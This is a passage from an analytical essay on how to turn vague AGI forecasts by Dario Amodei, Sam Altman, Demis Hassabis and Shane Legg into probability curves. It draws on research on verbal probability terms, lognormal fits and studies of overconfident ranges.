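The sixth study is the most relevant because beliefs about AGI are lopsided. It used a skewed distribution of exam scores, with a most common score of 7 and a median of 6. A score of 7 had a 25% chance, and about 65% of participants called it likely. A score of 6 had a 20% chance, and 72% called it likely. Scores from 1 to 4 had a combined chance of 25%, but only 20% of participants called those likely. People who read the graph correctly answered much like those who made mistakes, so misreading doesn't explain the result. The researchers conclude that a "likely" amount is a typical one, near the middle or the peak of the distribution, and that the word gives very little information about its probability.

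A converter who reads "most likely to happen in 2026-2027" as a probability above 50% is therefore adding something the phrase doesn't contain. If the converter looks up "likely", finds an average of 73%, and enters a 73% chance by the end of 2027 and 95% by the end of 2030, the fitted median is the start of January 2027. That curve also gives a 14% chance of arrival before the end of 2025, which nobody would take from Amodei's sentence. If the phrase means only that the curve peaks by the end of 2027, the chance by that date can be as low as 36%, with a median in May 2028, about 17 months later than under the first reading.

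The experiments are limited evidence about Amodei's statement. Their participants were mostly lay people guessing how experts would talk, with a finished graph in front of them, and none of them judged dates, whereas Amodei was describing his own belief. But the case against the 50% reading doesn't depend on the experiments, because a modal year can have a small probability, as Kokotajlo's 2028 does. Going by the experiments, listeners will probably hear more than 50% even when the true figure is on the page.

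Teigen and colleagues also describe earlier work in which people reserved "possible" for the extreme of a range. When shown batteries that lasted between 1.5 and 3.5 hours, they found it most natural to say that 3.5 hours was possible. If "possibly by 2026 or 2027" similarly marks the early extreme of Amodei's range, its probability could be well under 20%. However, this reading applies a finding about large amounts to early dates, and it conflicts with the phrase "most likely" from a few weeks before.

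### How Amodei restated the date in 2026

Amodei has since put numbers on his forecast.

Amodei first restated the claim in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), again in verbal form, writing that powerful AI "could be as little as 1–2 years away", or considerably further out. "As little as" describes the early edge of a range, so the phrase suits a 10th percentile better than a median. He presented the statement as a repetition of his 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, so it is unclear when the one to two years begin. He also cautioned that nothing in the new essay was meant to convey "certainty or even likelihood". Elsewhere in it, he asks readers to suppose that a country of 50 million geniuses appears in about 2027. That year is a premise for a thought experiment, but someone collecting forecasts could easily record it as a prediction.

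Amodei gave probabilities the following month in an interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Patel asked when an AI would be as good as a human video editor with six months in the job, and Amodei answered about the country of geniuses instead. He had a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing", that it would arrive in one to two years, maybe one to three. For arrival within ten years, he gave 90% at one point and "99%, 95%" at another. He attributed half of the remaining 10% to upheavals such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroys the chip factories, and half to doubts about tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

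Amodei also told Patel that he had said "2026, maybe 2027" in *Machines of Loving Grace*, and that he wouldn't be surprised to be off by a year or two. Within a few weeks, he had paraphrased that essay once as giving an earliest date and once as giving a central guess. A dataset based on the interview would record a prediction of 2026, while one based on the January essay would record only an earliest date.

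The ten-year figure limits what "almost certainly" can have meant. A cumulative probability never falls as the date moves later, so if Amodei gives 90% to arrival by February 2036, he can't give more than 90% to arrival by the end of 2030. Either he had lost some confidence since the Paris statement, or "almost certainly" meant 90% or less, in line with the intelligence analysts' averages. His other answer, "99%, 95%", would allow a higher reading without any loss of confidence. This argument assumes nothing about the shape of the curve, so it is more reliable than any of the fits.

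The 50/50 hunch can also be used to estimate a probability for "possibly", though this requires the lognormal. If Amodei's belief was the same in both years, the median he gave in 2026 should match the curve for 2025. Even odds within two years of the interview put the median at February 2028. A curve with that median and 95% by the end of 2030 gives a 46% chance by the end of 2027. Even odds within three years move the median to February 2029 and lower the chance by the end of 2027 to 8%. Amodei said "maybe" between the two horizons, and the range from 8% to 46% includes almost all the values that people give to "possibly".

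### One belief or two?

Ord treats the February sentence as a clarification of the January one. Whether that works depends on the probabilities assigned to the wording. If "most likely" means about 70% and "possibly" means about 20%, Amodei's confidence fell by 50 percentage points in a few weeks. Nothing in the two texts explains such a fall. In January he had just argued that the releases by the Chinese company DeepSeek did not change his dates.

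The simplest way to reconcile the statements is to read the January one as a claim about the most likely date, where the curve peaks. If "almost certainly" stays at 95%, the curve peaks by the end of 2027 as long as "possibly" means at least 36%. For example, the curve with even odds by February 2028 peaks in August 2027. It makes arrival by the end of 2027 slightly less likely than not, which is a fair use of "possibly", and it also agrees with the shorter version of the 2026 hunch.

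The other option is to keep the January probability above 50% and read "possibly" as an understatement, meaning perhaps 55% or 60%. A company addressing governments may well choose a cautious word. But the interview puts even odds at 2028 or 2029, so Amodei's expected date would have had to slip by several months to a year and a half. He told Patel that progress had gone about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two", a margin wide enough to cover a slip of this size.

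The two statements could also be consistent if they describe different events. Being smarter than almost all humans is a lower bar than the one in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where Amodei requires AI that surpasses Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields, works alone for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. The easier event could have a 55% chance by the end of 2027 and the harder one 40%. But in the January essay, Amodei also used "countries of geniuses in a datacenter" for the AI whose arrival he was predicting, so he seems to have had one event in mind.

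Amodei's two statements should count as one entry in a pool of forecasts, because he made them a few weeks apart about the same thing and entering both would double his weight. The February statement supplies the two points for the fit, and the January statement helps narrow the probability range for "possibly". If "possibly" means 36% to 50% and "almost certainly" means 84% to 95%, the fitted median falls between the end of 2027 and August 2028. With the February statement alone, "possibly" could mean 20% to 60%, and the median could fall between May 2027 and February 2029. The narrower range for the median depends on the lognormal shape and on reading the January statement as giving the distribution's peak.

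## Sam Altman's "a few thousand days": vague lengths of time

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, posted a short essay, *The Intelligence Age*, on his blog on 23 September 2024. He wrote, "It is possible that we will have superintelligence in a few thousand days (!)". He added that it may take longer, but that he was confident of getting there. Superintelligence usually means AI that outperforms people in every area, which is a higher bar than AGI.

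The sentence makes three claims. Altman first says superintelligence is possible in a few thousand days, which gives a rough length of time, but the probability could be almost anything. He then says it may take longer, which puts some probability beyond that point, but he doesn't say how much. Finally, he says he is confident of getting there, but he gives no date, so this only limits the probability of never. None of the claims gives a median, so someone could have written the sentence honestly whether they gave even odds of superintelligence by 2030 or by 2070.

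### From days to dates

News outlets converted the phrase anyway. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'*, written for Fortune, took it to mean 2,000 to 5,000 days, or 5.5 to nearly 14 years. The technology site TechSpot took 3,000 days, or 8.2 years. Counting from the day of the post gives these dates:

| Days | Years | Date | Who used it |
|---|---|---|---|
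| 2,000 | 5.5 | March 2030 | Fortune, lower end |
| 3,000 | 8.2 | December 2032 | TechSpot |
| 4,000 | 11.0 | September 2035 | – |
| 5,000 | 13.7 | June 2038 | Fortune, upper end |

A thousand days is 2.7 years, so taking "a few" to mean four instead of three moves the date 2.7 years later. If Altman had written "a few years", the same change would move it by one year.

Two clues favour a number near 3,000. The essay opens with a prediction about "the next couple of decades", but Altman wrote "a few" for the days, which counts a little against 2,000. OpenAI had also said in May 2023 that superintelligence might be achievable within ten years, and about 3,160 days of that period remained when Altman posted his essay. He may have been restating the company's earlier timeline in a more striking unit, and his exclamation mark suggests that he expected the figure to surprise people.

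### Whether "possible" marks an early date

Fortune's range and TechSpot's single figure are estimates of how long "a few thousand days" is, not of how likely Altman thought arrival was within that time. The important word for judging that likelihood is "possible".

Looking up "possible" as a probability doesn't help much, because its values vary so widely. The battery experiments, in which people called the longest battery life "possible", are more useful. In *Verbal Probabilities: an Alternative Approach*, Teigen, Juanchich and Filkuková found that such "possible" values were unlikely, and that speakers used "certain" for low values. The review *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* reports the same split between "will" and "can". People name the shortest life when asked how long a battery *will* last, and the longest when asked how long it *can* last. So "will" works like "at least"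 and "can" like "up to".

Juanchich and colleagues note that these extremes can be rare. For example, people say that a battery "will" last for the minimum time, although only 5–10% of batteries last exactly that long. If Altman's "possible" marks a similarly rare extreme, then "a few thousand days" falls at around the 5th to 10th percentile of his distribution.

As with Amodei's "possibly", this inference extends a finding about large amounts to early dates. The extension is reasonable when the subject is speed, because the shortest time corresponds to the highest speed. A courier who "can deliver in two days" is quoting the shortest delivery time. Altman's sentence fits this pattern, since the only correction he allows for is that it may take longer. If he had meant a median, he could just as easily have said that it might come sooner.

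*Can > Will* (Teigen and Filkuková, 2013) concluded that predictions of what can happen are extreme but that people believe them to be probable. A speaker can use "possible" for the early end of a range while the audience hears a date to expect, which may be how a statement of possibility came to be read as a forecast of 8.2 years. The probability readers infer also depends on what is being predicted. Filkuková and Teigen's *Interpretations of "can" and "will" in Consumer Communication About Risks and Benefits* found, in five experiments on cosmetics, drugs and other products, that people thought side effects that "can" happen were more frequent than intended benefits. Someone who dreads superintelligence might likewise infer a higher chance from Altman's sentence than someone who looks forward to it, though nobody has tested that.

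The contrast between "can" and "will" does not always appear. *Textual health warning labels on snus (Swedish moist snuff)* tested whether a warning with "can" suggests a more severe but less likely harm than one with "will". The differences in severity and likelihood were not statistically significant, although the difference in likelihood over ten years came close. Like Altman's readers, the participants were not shown a range of outcomes, so the result is a reason to doubt that audiences notice the difference between the words. It is weaker evidence about speakers, who know their own range and choose a word to fit it.

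On balance, an early percentile is the better reading. It could be the 10th, but people seldom build an essay around something they think has a one-in-ten chance, especially an essay as enthusiastic as Altman's. The 25th percentile is also plausible, and the median is possible.

### A mixture of twelve readings

A converter can give each reading a weight and average the resulting curves instead of choosing one reading. Building this average, called a mixture, requires one distribution for the number of days Altman meant and another for the percentile he meant.

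Suppose "a few thousand" means 2,000 with a weight of 20%, 3,000 with 40%, 4,000 with 30% and 5,000 with 10%, and that the phrase marks the 10th percentile with a weight of 40%, the 25th with 40% and the median with 20%. Both sets of weights are judgements based on the clues above, and someone else could defend different ones. Treating the two choices as independent gives twelve readings.

Each reading fixes one point on a lognormal curve, and with an assumed spread the median follows from the same formula as for Amodei's February sentence. For 3,000 days as a 25th percentile with a spread of 1, the median wait is $8.21 \times e^{0.674} = 16.1$ years, so the median falls in 2040. The full set of medians, with a spread of 1 throughout, looks like this:

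| Days meant | As the 10th percentile | As the 25th percentile | As the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2044 | 2035 | 2030 |
| 3,000 | 2054 | 2040 | 2032 |
| 4,000 | 2064 | 2046 | 2035 |
| 5,000 | 2074 | 2051 | 2038 |

The same sentence supports medians 44 years apart. To get a single distribution, the converter averages the twelve curves. If $n_i$ is the number of days converted to years, $z_j$ is the standard normal value for the percentile, and $a_i$ and $b_j$ are their weights, then

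$$F(t) = \sum_i \sum_j a_i\,b_j\,\Phi\left(\frac{\ln(t/n_i)}{\sigma} + z_j\right)$$

When $t$ equals $n_i$, the logarithm is zero, so each curve passes through its own percentile at its own date. The next table compares the mixture with two of the single readings.

| Conversion | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 days as a median, spread 1 | 2027 | 2032 | 2054 |
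| 3,000 days as a 10th percentile, spread 1 | 2032 | 2054 | 2131 |
| Mixture of twelve, spread 1 | 2029 | 2043 | 2106 |
| Mixture of twelve, spread 0.5 | 2030 | 2037 | 2053 |

With a spread of 1, the middle 80% of the mixture covers 77 years. Adding a 10% probability that it never happens, which is compatible with being "confident", would move the median from late 2043 to early 2047 and leave no date for the 90th percentile.

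Most of this width comes from the assumed spread, which accounts for about three quarters of the mixture's variance on the logarithmic scale. Uncertainty about the percentile accounts for 17%, and uncertainty about how many days "a few thousand" means accounts for only 6%. Asking Altman what odds he had in mind would therefore reduce the uncertainty more than asking whether he meant three thousand days or four. With a spread of 0.5, the order reverses. The curves are then steep enough that different percentiles lie close together in time, so the number of days contributes 21% of the variance and the percentile 15%.

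Altman presumably had something like one of the twelve curves in mind. The mixture adds the converter's doubt about which one it was, so it doesn't describe what he believed. It is still the right input to a linear pool, where averaging over readings and averaging over speakers are the same operation. The table of twelve medians would be more informative in a profile of Altman's views.

Altman's later remarks don't clearly narrow the choice. In a 2025 interview with Die Welt, quoted by Fortune (2025), he said he would be "very surprised" if there were no models by 2030 that do things people cannot. That is an easier event than superintelligence, since a machine can do some things that people cannot without being better than them at everything. Even if "very surprised" implies a 90% chance, the remark is compatible with the mixture, which gives superintelligence a 17% chance by the end of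 2030. In 2026 he suggested that more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them by the end of 2028, according to Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world "not prepared" as AGI feels close*. That deadline is 1,560 days after the essay, which is early for "a few thousand". But the claim is about total capacity, which many ordinary systems could supply together. He also said "could" again, so this date may be another early edge.

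### AGI "by the end of the year"

Altman gave a much firmer date in August 2026. He told Heath that OpenAI was "not quite yet" at AGI but would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year (*Inside OpenAI's Reboot*, TIME, 2026). In the same article, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said the company was "80% of the way" to AGI. Chen's figure measures progress, but a careless converter could record it as an 80% chance.

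The first obstacle to treating the August statement as an update and sliding the 2024 curve forward is that the two statements are about different events. Altman distinguished between them at a conference in December 2024, where, as Heath reported for The Verge, he guessed that AGI would come sooner than most people think and matter much less, with "a long continuation" between it and superintelligence. On Fortune's reading of the essay, superintelligence would arrive 3.2 to 11.4 years after the end of 2026, so both statements could be accurate. To derive one date from the other, a converter would need a distribution for the length of the continuation, and "long" is even vaguer than "a few thousand days".

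Altman is also the judge of his own forecast, since a system *he would call* AGI exists when he decides to call it that, and his usage has changed. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* recounts that in October 2025 he called the term "hugely overloaded" and offered a different goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI* reports that he told Forbes "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it", then said a few days later that he had meant it spiritually, not literally.

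Retellings can also change who judges whether the claim has come true. eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* (2026) describes the system as one that OpenAI would call AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, but Altman's wording doesn't commit him to that definition.

Finally, the system would be internal. OpenAI could have it in December 2026 and not show it to anyone outside the company until much later, if ever. Outsiders would then be estimating the date of an announcement, which depends on competition, safety reviews and share sales as well as on what the system can do. The August statement belongs in a dataset as a separate entry, with a high probability that the exact event Altman described happens by the end of 2026.

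Within days, on 3 September, Greg Brockman declared that AGI had arrived, as OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. At a briefing covered in Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he presented this as a personal belief and left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, a reference to an earlier agreement with Microsoft, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes the passage from The New Stack.

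On a podcast shortly before the launch, Altman called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" and said it was "sort of" here, or "close, at least", according to the Australian magazine Information Age. The magazine also reported objections to Brockman's claim. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales expected Astra to fail at trivial things that an eight-year-old can do. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney pointed out that OpenAI has also defined AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", without saying which humans or at what. OpenAI's own test of economically valuable work, GDPval, would bear on the charter's definition, but TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* found no GDPval result in the launch materials.

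OpenAI's later statements use other milestones. *'We now have an AI research intern'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 29 September Altman said OpenAI had reached its goal of an "AI research intern". On 1 December he predicted that the acceleration of AI would continue through 2027 and that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, according to *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). Taken literally, that is a forecast of superintelligence. If those models came out by the end of 2027, they would arrive less than 1,200 days after the essay, sooner than any of the twelve readings of "a few thousand" allows. But a converter who recorded the prediction as a superintelligence forecast would be defining the event by the seller's description of an unreleased product.

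## Demis Hassabis's "two to three years": ranges given in interviews

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, usually gives a range when he dates AGI. In October 2026 he told Ben Cohen of the Wall Street Journal that it could come in two to three years, according to InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»: глава Google DeepMind змінив прогноз щодо появи загального ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the interview. The range alone doesn't show how much probability Hassabis puts between the two numbers. Depending on that probability, his chance of AGI by the end of 2030 is anywhere from about 70% to nearly 100%.

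### The statements since March 2025

In March 2025 Hassabis told NBC News that AGI would probably arrive in "five to 10 years" (Fortune, 2025). He put a percentage on the same range in a WIRED video interview released that June, *Demis Hassabis On The Future of Work in the Age of AI* (2025). In July he put a percentage on a specific date in an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Demis Hassabis*).

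At Davos in January 2026, the moderator asked Hassabis whether he stood by his earlier estimate of a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade. He replied that he was "still on the same kind of timeline". Later in the conversation, which the World Economic Forum transcribed, he called AGI "five to 10 years away". He gave a shorter range at a summit in India the following month, according to CEOInterviews' *Demis Hassabis on AGI*. In April, he called AGI within five years very likely, according to a Chinese news report, 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). In May he spoke at Stanford, and McDowell (2026) published the talk with a transcript.

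| When | What he said | Dates this implies | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | five to ten years | March 2030 – March 2035 | "likely" (paraphrase) |
| June 2025 | in the next five to ten years | June 2030 – June 2035 | "maybe 50%" |
| July 2025 | in the next five years, "by 2030 let's say" | by 2030 | "sort of 50%" |
| January 2026 | five to ten years | January 2031 – January 2036 | 50% by the end of the decade (moderator's figure) |
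| February 2026 | "maybe in the next five to eight years" | February 2031 – February 2034 | none |
| April 2026 | within five years | by April 2031 | very likely (paraphrase) |
| May 2026 | 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029 – 2031 | none |
| October 2026 | two to three years | October 2028 – October 2029 | none |

In July 2026 he also described AGI as "only a few short years away", which, like Altman's "a few", doesn't specify a number. The Journal's profile contrasted the October range with "three to five years" from earlier in 2026.

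Between March 2025 and January 2026, the phrase "five to ten years" stayed the same while the dates it implied moved ten months later. Hassabis said at Davos that his timeline had not changed, so he was probably repeating the phrase without recalculating it. The 50% figure is the better record of his view in that period because it is tied to a calendar date.

### What counts as AGI for Hassabis

Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. In India he said this definition "has never changed", according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. He told Fridman that he would want to test a system on tens of thousands of cognitive tasks, then give a few hundred of the world's top experts a month or two to look for an obvious flaw. At Davos he also counted working robotics as part of AGI.

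Hassabis has also proposed an "Einstein test", in which a system is trained only on what people knew up to a certain year and then tested on whether it can make Einstein's discoveries. In his interview with Fridman, the cut-off was 1900 and the system had to find both special and general relativity. In India, the cut-off was 1911 and the target was general relativity alone. InternetUA gives a cut-off of 1901 and, as the target, the papers Einstein published in 1905. The 1911 version is easier in one respect, because special relativity would already be in the training data.

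Hassabis has also varied what passing the test would prove. In India he said that a system able to do this would be AGI, but with Fridman he wanted several such feats in different fields, plus consistent performance everywhere else. Someone converting his claims into a distribution can't quantify these differences, but they mean that some of the shortening from "five to ten years" to "two to three" could come from a change in what he counts as AGI, even though the wording of his definition has stayed the same.

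### Four readings of two numbers

Read as hard limits, "two to three years" means that AGI will arrive no sooner than two years after the interview and no later than three. This is the most literal reading and the least believable, since it assigns zero probability to a date one month outside the range.

The range could be a central 80% interval, with the two numbers as the 10th and 90th percentiles. Forecasters often report uncertainty this way, but they normally say so.

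**A central 50% interval.** Here the numbers are the quartiles, and arrival is as likely to fall outside the range as inside it.

"Two to three years" may mean that the speaker can place the median only to within a year. In that case the range doesn't show how wide the distribution is, and whoever converts the claim has to assume a width.

For the two interval readings, the range fixes a lognormal completely. If it runs from $a$ to $b$ years and $z$ is the standard normal value of the upper end (1.28 for an 80% interval, 0.674 for a 50% interval), then

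$$m = \sqrt{ab} \qquad \sigma = \frac{\ln(b/a)}{2z}$$

The median is the geometric mean of the two ends because the lognormal is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale. For two to three years it is $\sqrt{6} \approx 2.45$ years. The spread is $0.405/2.56 = 0.16$ on the 80% reading and $0.405/1.35 = 0.30$ on the 50% reading. Counting from 21 October 2026, the end of 2030 is 4.2 years away, so on the 50% reading the chance by then is

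$$\Phi\left(\frac{\ln(4.2/2.45)}{0.30}\right) = \Phi(1.79) \approx 96\%$$

The table gives the same calculation for the other readings. The hard-limits row distributes the probability evenly over the year, and the last row uses an assumed spread of 1.

| Reading | By end of 2027 | By end of 2028 | By end of 2030 | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limits | 0% | 20% | 100% | September 2029 |
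| Central 80% interval | under 0.1% | 24% | nearly 100% | October 2029 |
| Central 50% interval | 1% | 36% | 96% | May 2030 |
| Location of the median | 24% | 46% | 70% | August 2035 |

All four readings have a median of April 2029, so a dataset that stores only medians could not distinguish them. Their tails differ, however. The probability of AGI before 2028 is 24% on the last reading and almost zero on the others.

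The last reading puts only 16% of the probability between two and three years, which looks odd at first. It is also the least precise of the four. If the median could be anywhere in that range, the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 could be anywhere from 63% to 77%, and uncertainty about the spread of 1 would widen that interval.

The choice of preposition can also change the probability distribution. "*In* two to three years" suggests that arrival before the two-year mark would be a surprise, while "*within* two to three years" sets a rough deadline and allows for AGI as early as next month. English-language reports of the October interview use "within".

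### Checking the readings against his percentages

Hassabis gave both a range and a percentage several times, so we can test the readings on his answers. He told WIRED "In the next five to 10 years, that would be maybe 50% chance", which on its own could describe a central 50% interval or even odds by some date in that period. His answer to Fridman a few weeks later helps decide between these, because he put the 50% at five years. If he also placed 50% between years five and ten, he would be certain of AGI within ten years, and nothing else he said that summer suggests that.

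In mid-2025, Hassabis's median was roughly five years, the near end of his usual "five to ten years" range. This is inconsistent with the interval readings. The chance of AGI by year five would be 10% if the range were a central 80% interval, 25% if it were a central 50% interval, and zero if its ends were hard limits. Only the median reading allows a 50% chance by year five, and only if the median is at the near end of the range rather than the middle.

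The Davos conversation points the same way, and there the range and the percentage came within the same half hour or so. The end of 2030 was just under five years off, so even odds by then again puts the median at the near end. (If "the end of the decade" meant the end of 2029, the median would fall outside the range altogether.)

The size of his change of mind also seems to favor the median reading. In January 2026 Hassabis stood by a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2030. If the October range is a central 80% interval, he went from 50% to near certainty in nine months. On the median reading, he went from 50% to about 70%. In October he said, "I'm updating nearer and nearer," which sounds more like the smaller change. He had also told Fridman that it was "kind of 50/50" whether AGI needed new ideas or just more scaling. Someone who thinks an unknown breakthrough may be necessary has reason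 to keep a long right tail.

How far this carries over to October is uncertain. The percentages are at least nine months old, and Hassabis could since have become more confident about the date as well as moving it earlier. The moderator supplied the Davos figure, and Hassabis accepted it without repeating it. He may also have stopped putting his median at the near end of his ranges. In May 2026 he told Axios that he still broadly expected AGI around 2030 and saw 2029 as a possibility (Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026)), which puts his expectation in the middle of "three to five years" rather than at its near end. If he has gone back to putting his median at the near end, the October claim has a median of October 2028 and, with a spread of 1, a 77% chance by the end of 2030.

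The median reading therefore fits his statements best, and 70% to 77% is a fairer conversion than 96%. If the median is April 2029, a spread of 0.5 instead of 1 would give 86%.

### How often ranges contain the answer

Psychologists have tested people's ranges by asking questions with known answers and counting how many ranges contained the answer. Alpert and Raiffa (1982), in *A Progress Report on the Training of Probability Assessors*, asked Harvard students about quantities such as annual US egg production. Ranges that should have contained the truth half the time did so about a third of the time. After the students received feedback on their results, their ranges contained the truth more often, but still less than half the time.

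Business leaders also give forecast ranges that are too narrow. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013), in *Managerial Miscalibration*, collected more than 13,300 forecasts of stock market returns from US financial executives over ten years. The executives gave 80% intervals, but the actual return fell inside them only 36% of the time.

Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates*, found that people gave better-calibrated ranges when they estimated the low and high ends separately than when they gave a range in one step. Even so, the ranges were sometimes only 40% as wide as they needed to be. An interview answer like "two to three years" is a range given in one step, with no time to consider each end.

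In *When 90% Confidence Intervals Are 50% Certain* (2005), Teigen and Jørgensen found that people give ranges of about the same width whether they are asked for high or low confidence. When people then judged how likely a supposed 90% interval was to contain the answer, they often said 50% or less. The width of a range is therefore a poor guide to the speaker's confidence even when someone has specified a confidence level, and in an interview nobody does. This is a reason to avoid the 80% reading of Hassabis's range, whether or not he is right about AGI.

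Low hit rates don't justify widening his range if the distribution is meant to record what Hassabis believes. An overconfident person holds a narrow distribution, and a converter who widens it is recording a different belief. If the distribution is meant to forecast AGI, a correction is reasonable, but it should be made in a separate step that readers can see and undo.

The executives' results show how large such a correction might be. If forecast errors follow a bell curve, an 80% interval that contains only 36% of outcomes is too narrow by a factor of about 2.7. Applying that factor to the 80% reading of "two to three years" raises the spread from 0.16 to 0.43 and lowers the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 from nearly 100% to 89%. The correction assumes that AGI is as likely to come sooner than the range as later, on the logarithmic scale, but hit rates provide no evidence for this. It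 also uses an error rate from one-year market forecasts, which executives can check and learn from every year, while nobody has a comparable record for the arrival of AGI. A converter who has already chosen the median reading with a spread of 1 should not widen the curve again for the same reason.

### What the retellings changed

Press reports gave the October remark in different forms. Kanchwala writes "two to three years" in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, but the headline gives only the later number. The page summary at 澎湃新闻 gives only the earlier one, saying AGI may arrive "within two years". The French headline of 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026) means "as early as 2028", while the article gives 2028 or even 2029.

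These versions imply different forecasts. The central 50% reading gives a 25% chance of AGI within two years and 75% within three, while the median reading gives 42% and 58%. Treating each headline as a median would give October 2028 from one and October 2029 from another, though both came from the same interview.

The reports also use different verbs. Kanchwala wrote that Hassabis "now expects" AGI in two to three years, as did Hunt (2026) in *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years*, while InternetUA's Ukrainian wording translates as AGI "may appear" in that time. "Expects" suggests a median, and "may" could mark an early percentile. Both English reports quote Hassabis saying "It's soon" and "I'm updating nearer and nearer" but paraphrase the range, so we can't tell from them which verb is closer to what he said.

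News coverage changed his earlier remarks in similar ways. After the May interview with Axios, in which he expected AGI in 2030 but thought 2029 was possible, one headline read *AGI could be here in three years, says DeepMind CEO* (2026). Asia Business Daily reported the "five to eight years" he gave in India as a prediction that AGI was highly likely to emerge some time after 2030, which replaces the range with a lower bound.

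Transcripts can be wrong too. The automated transcript of the Stanford talk has Hassabis placing AGI "maybe like 20, 30 plus or minus a year" away. He almost certainly said "2030", because he called AGI "only a few years away" in the same sentence, but a program searching for numbers could record a forecast of 20 to 30 years. 澎湃新闻 reported the remark as three to five years with an error of no more than one year, which counts the one-year margin twice because the range already includes it.

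### How to record an interview remark

Most of these errors would be easy to avoid if whoever collects the remark wrote down a few things before converting anything:

- The exact words, including small ones such as "maybe", "could" and "within". If the only source is a paraphrase, the record should mark it as one. Where a transcript looks odd, the recording is the authority.
- The question. Levy suggested "five years away", and Hassabis began his reply with "Yeah" before giving a longer range with a 50% chance. Fridman introduced the subject by telling him, "You've estimated that we'll have AGI by 2030," and Hassabis answered with even odds. A record of the question alone would have turned a coin toss into a firm prediction.
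- The date of the conversation, not of publication. McDowell's page is from 18 June, but Hassabis spoke at Stanford in May. The original duration should stay in the record beside any calendar dates that someone calculates from it.
- The event, with any definition or test the speaker gave in the same conversation. For Davos that includes robotics.
- Any probability, the date it applies to, and who said it first.

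The reading and the fitted curve should go in separate columns so readers who prefer a different reading can redo the conversion. For the October claim, anyone working from Kanchwala's or Hunt's report should enter the range as a paraphrase, leave the question blank, and check both against the Journal's profile before fitting a curve.

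## Shane Legg's 2028: a single date and an assumed curve

Journalists usually quote Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind and its Chief AGI Scientist, as giving AGI a 50% chance by 2028. In a 2023 profile, TIME traced the figure to a 2011 interview on LessWrong. Unlike Hassabis's ranges, the quotation contains both a date and a probability, so it fixes one point on the arrival curve, but not the curve's width. Legg published enough other figures to calculate the width, but in 2011 he gave two sets that imply very different widths.

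### Three years of predictions

Legg (2009), in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, reviewed his predictions at the end of the year. For a decade he had been predicting roughly human-level AGI in 2025. When he tried to quantify that belief, he found that 2025 was his mode but his mean was 2028, because the probability he gave to the 2030s pulled the mean later. He also gave a "90% credibility region" of 2018 to 2036.

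On the last day of 2011, Legg wrote that he was leaving his prediction unchanged, as a lognormal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025, assuming "nothing crazy happens like a nuclear war". Earlier that year, the LessWrong interviewer had asked him by what years he saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level machine intelligence, and he answered 2018, 2028 and 2050. So 2028 is the mean of the lognormal distribution but the median of his interview forecast.

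Reports of these predictions used different numbers. Al Fin (2009), in *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*, put the mode in the headline ("2025!"). TIME used the median. AGIRecord's *Shane Legg* page listed 2018 as his predicted arrival date and marked him wrong when that year passed, but Legg had given AGI only a 10% chance of arriving by then.

### Solving the curve from a mean and a mode

Counting from the start of 2012, the mean is 16 years away and the mode 13. Dividing the lognormal's formula for the mean by its formula for the mode removes the median $m$ and leaves only the spread:

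$$\frac{\text{mean}}{\text{mode}} = \frac{m\,e^{\sigma^2/2}}{m\,e^{-\sigma^2}} = e^{3\sigma^2/2}$$

Taking logarithms gives the spread, and putting that back into the formula for the mean gives the median:

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{3}\ln\tfrac{16}{13}} = 0.37 \qquad m = 16\,e^{-\sigma^2/2} = 14.93$$

The median wait of 14.93 years ends in early December 2026. The 90th percentile is $14.93 \times e^{1.28 \times 0.37} \approx 24$ years, or January 2036. The chance of arrival is 0.7% by the start of 2018 and 2% by the end of that year.

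The median is more reliable than the spread. Legg gave whole years, and if each could be off by six months in either direction, the median would move by at most six months, but the spread could range from 0.30 to 0.43 and the 90th percentile from late 2033 to early 2038.

The calculation did not use Legg's 90% region, so we can check the fit against it. If the curve starts at the beginning of 2010, when he first gave the mean and mode, its spread is 0.35 and its median again falls in December 2026. The shortest interval containing 90% of the probability runs from early 2018 to mid-2037, close to his 2018 to 2036. An interval leaving 5% on each side runs from mid-2019 to early 2040, a worse match. He probably meant the shortest interval, which would make 2036 roughly his 90th percentile rather than his 95th.

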